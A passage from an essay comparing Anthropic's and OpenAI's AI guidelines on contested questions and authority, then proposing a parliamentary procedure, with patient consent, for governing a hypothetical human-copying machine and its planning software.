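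Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude and OpenAI's October 2026 Model Spec treat contested questions similarly. Anthropic wants Claude to be fair to people across political and moral divides. By default, Claude should give balanced information and keep its opinion to itself on questions where informed people disagree because their values differ, such as the ethics of abortion. Where the evidence is clear, it should state the facts plainly even if some people dislike them. OpenAI also makes objectivity the default, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Users can ask for a particular point of view, but the model shouldn't guess that they want one.

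OpenAI also warns that a model undermines human agency if it privately decides what someone really wants or "what future society should choose" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). The model may point out something a user has overlooked, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as a decision she has already made. This is a sensible limit for the copying machine. If a planner predicts that Tom, who dreads the machine, would change his mind after a month of philosophy, it still shouldn't scan him as though he had already changed it.

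The two companies also keep the highest-level decisions for themselves. OpenAI sets the boundaries in the Spec. Developers direct their own products within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. The most basic rules come only from the Spec, and no user can override them. Anthropic writes and revises Claude's constitution, and its official processes have the last word on safety when people with authority over Claude disagree. It justifies this by saying that current laws and norms make it responsible for Claude, and doesn't claim any special wisdom. This reason implies that the arrangement should change if the law makes somebody else responsible.

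Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's reliance on rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. The difference could matter for copies, because a rule written without copies in mind may give a strange result, while a model that relies on its character has to work out for itself what a good agent would do. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that OpenAI wants its models to use judgment when their instructions run out. Mowshowitz complains, however, that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully behave as the Spec describes.

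Both rulebooks work better for conversation than for action. If a daughter asks whether her copied mother is still alive, a model can describe what happened and explain why people disagree. A planner that has to choose between treating and scanning a thousand patients can't be balanced like this, because choosing either plan means taking a side. The company could let the hospital supply the definition of death, since developers may direct a model within the company's boundaries. That is better than the company choosing for every hospital, but it leaves a decision about a thousand lives to whoever fills in the hospital's settings, unless the law limits what they can enter.

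### A procedure for copied patients

A country that expects to use copying machines could give each of these bodies the task it is best placed to do. A commission would collect the facts and describe the possible rules. A citizens' assembly would hear evidence and recommend one. Parliament would vote on the recommendation, because voters can hold parliament to account. Patients would make the choices that parliament left to them.

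| Question | Who decides |
|---|---|
| How often does a scan lose memories or change a person's character? | Engineers and doctors, who publish the error rates |
| How reliable must a scan be before hospitals may use it? | Parliament, after the assembly's advice |
| Does the copy inherit the patient's house, debts and marriage? | Parliament, separately for each |
| Is life as a copy worth having? | The patient |
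| What may the hospital's planner do? | Parliament sets the limits and developers build them in |

A single rule has to cover anything other people must rely on, so banks, courts and families can't each use their own definition. Parliament can still give different answers for different purposes. The rule should also limit each patient to one running copy and forbid anyone to delete a copy or switch it off over an unpaid bill, because nobody yet knows whether copies have experiences. The planner should count deaths under each definition parliament has listed, and should never scan a patient just because one of the totals is lower.

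Patients can decide for themselves whether to be copied, and a hospital should record their choice before its planner starts work. Some patients will arrive unconscious and without having left instructions. Treatment gives such a patient a 95 per cent chance of surviving by anyone's definition. Scanning her is certain to save her if she would have thought of copying as survival, and certain to kill her, by her own standard, if she wouldn't. Treatment is therefore better unless more than 95 per cent of patients like her would have accepted copying as survival. Researchers can estimate that share by studying people's opinions, without settling whether copying really is survival.

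People who are certain that copying kills will object that consent isn't enough. In their view, the hospital would be killing a woman who would very probably have recovered, and she would have consented because she believed a false theory. Parliament can reduce this disagreement by at first allowing a scan only after treatment has failed, as in Plan C. The objectors would then see much less harm in the scan, since the patient is about to die anyway. If the machine can't scan a dying brain, parliament has to decide whether patients may choose the scanner while they could still recover. The closest existing question is probably assisted dying, which countries have answered differently.

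Parliament should publish, with its decision, the forecast under every definition it considered, the scanner's error rates, its reasons for the rule, and the dissenting members' reasons for voting against it. Some reasons should not count, such as the shortage of hospital beds that the Harvard committee cited. Any company that would earn money from running copies should disclose this before giving evidence to the commission or the assembly.

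Any patient should be able to refuse a scan, even if treatment has failed, and to withdraw consent at any time before the machine starts. Doctors and nurses who think the machine kills people should be able to refuse to operate it, if the hospital can find someone else who will. A copy who thinks the patient died should be able to take a new name and give up her place in the family without losing the protection other copies have. Banks, insurers and prosecutors shouldn't be able to opt out, because the common rule exists so that people can rely on them to treat every case alike.

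The law should expire after five years unless parliament renews it. Parliament should review it sooner if engineers build a scanner that leaves the brain unharmed, if researchers find good evidence about whether copies have experiences, or if scans go wrong at higher rates than those published. It should also state in advance what evidence would make it refuse to extend copying to healthier patients.

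By the first review there will be copies who want a say in it. The assembly should hear from them, and if there is a referendum, officials should count their ballots separately. If the result is the same with and without those ballots, it should stand. Otherwise, the existing protections for copies should continue and hospitals should stop making new copies until the next vote. Parliament should agree to this before the first scan, while nobody knows how many copies there will be or how they would vote.
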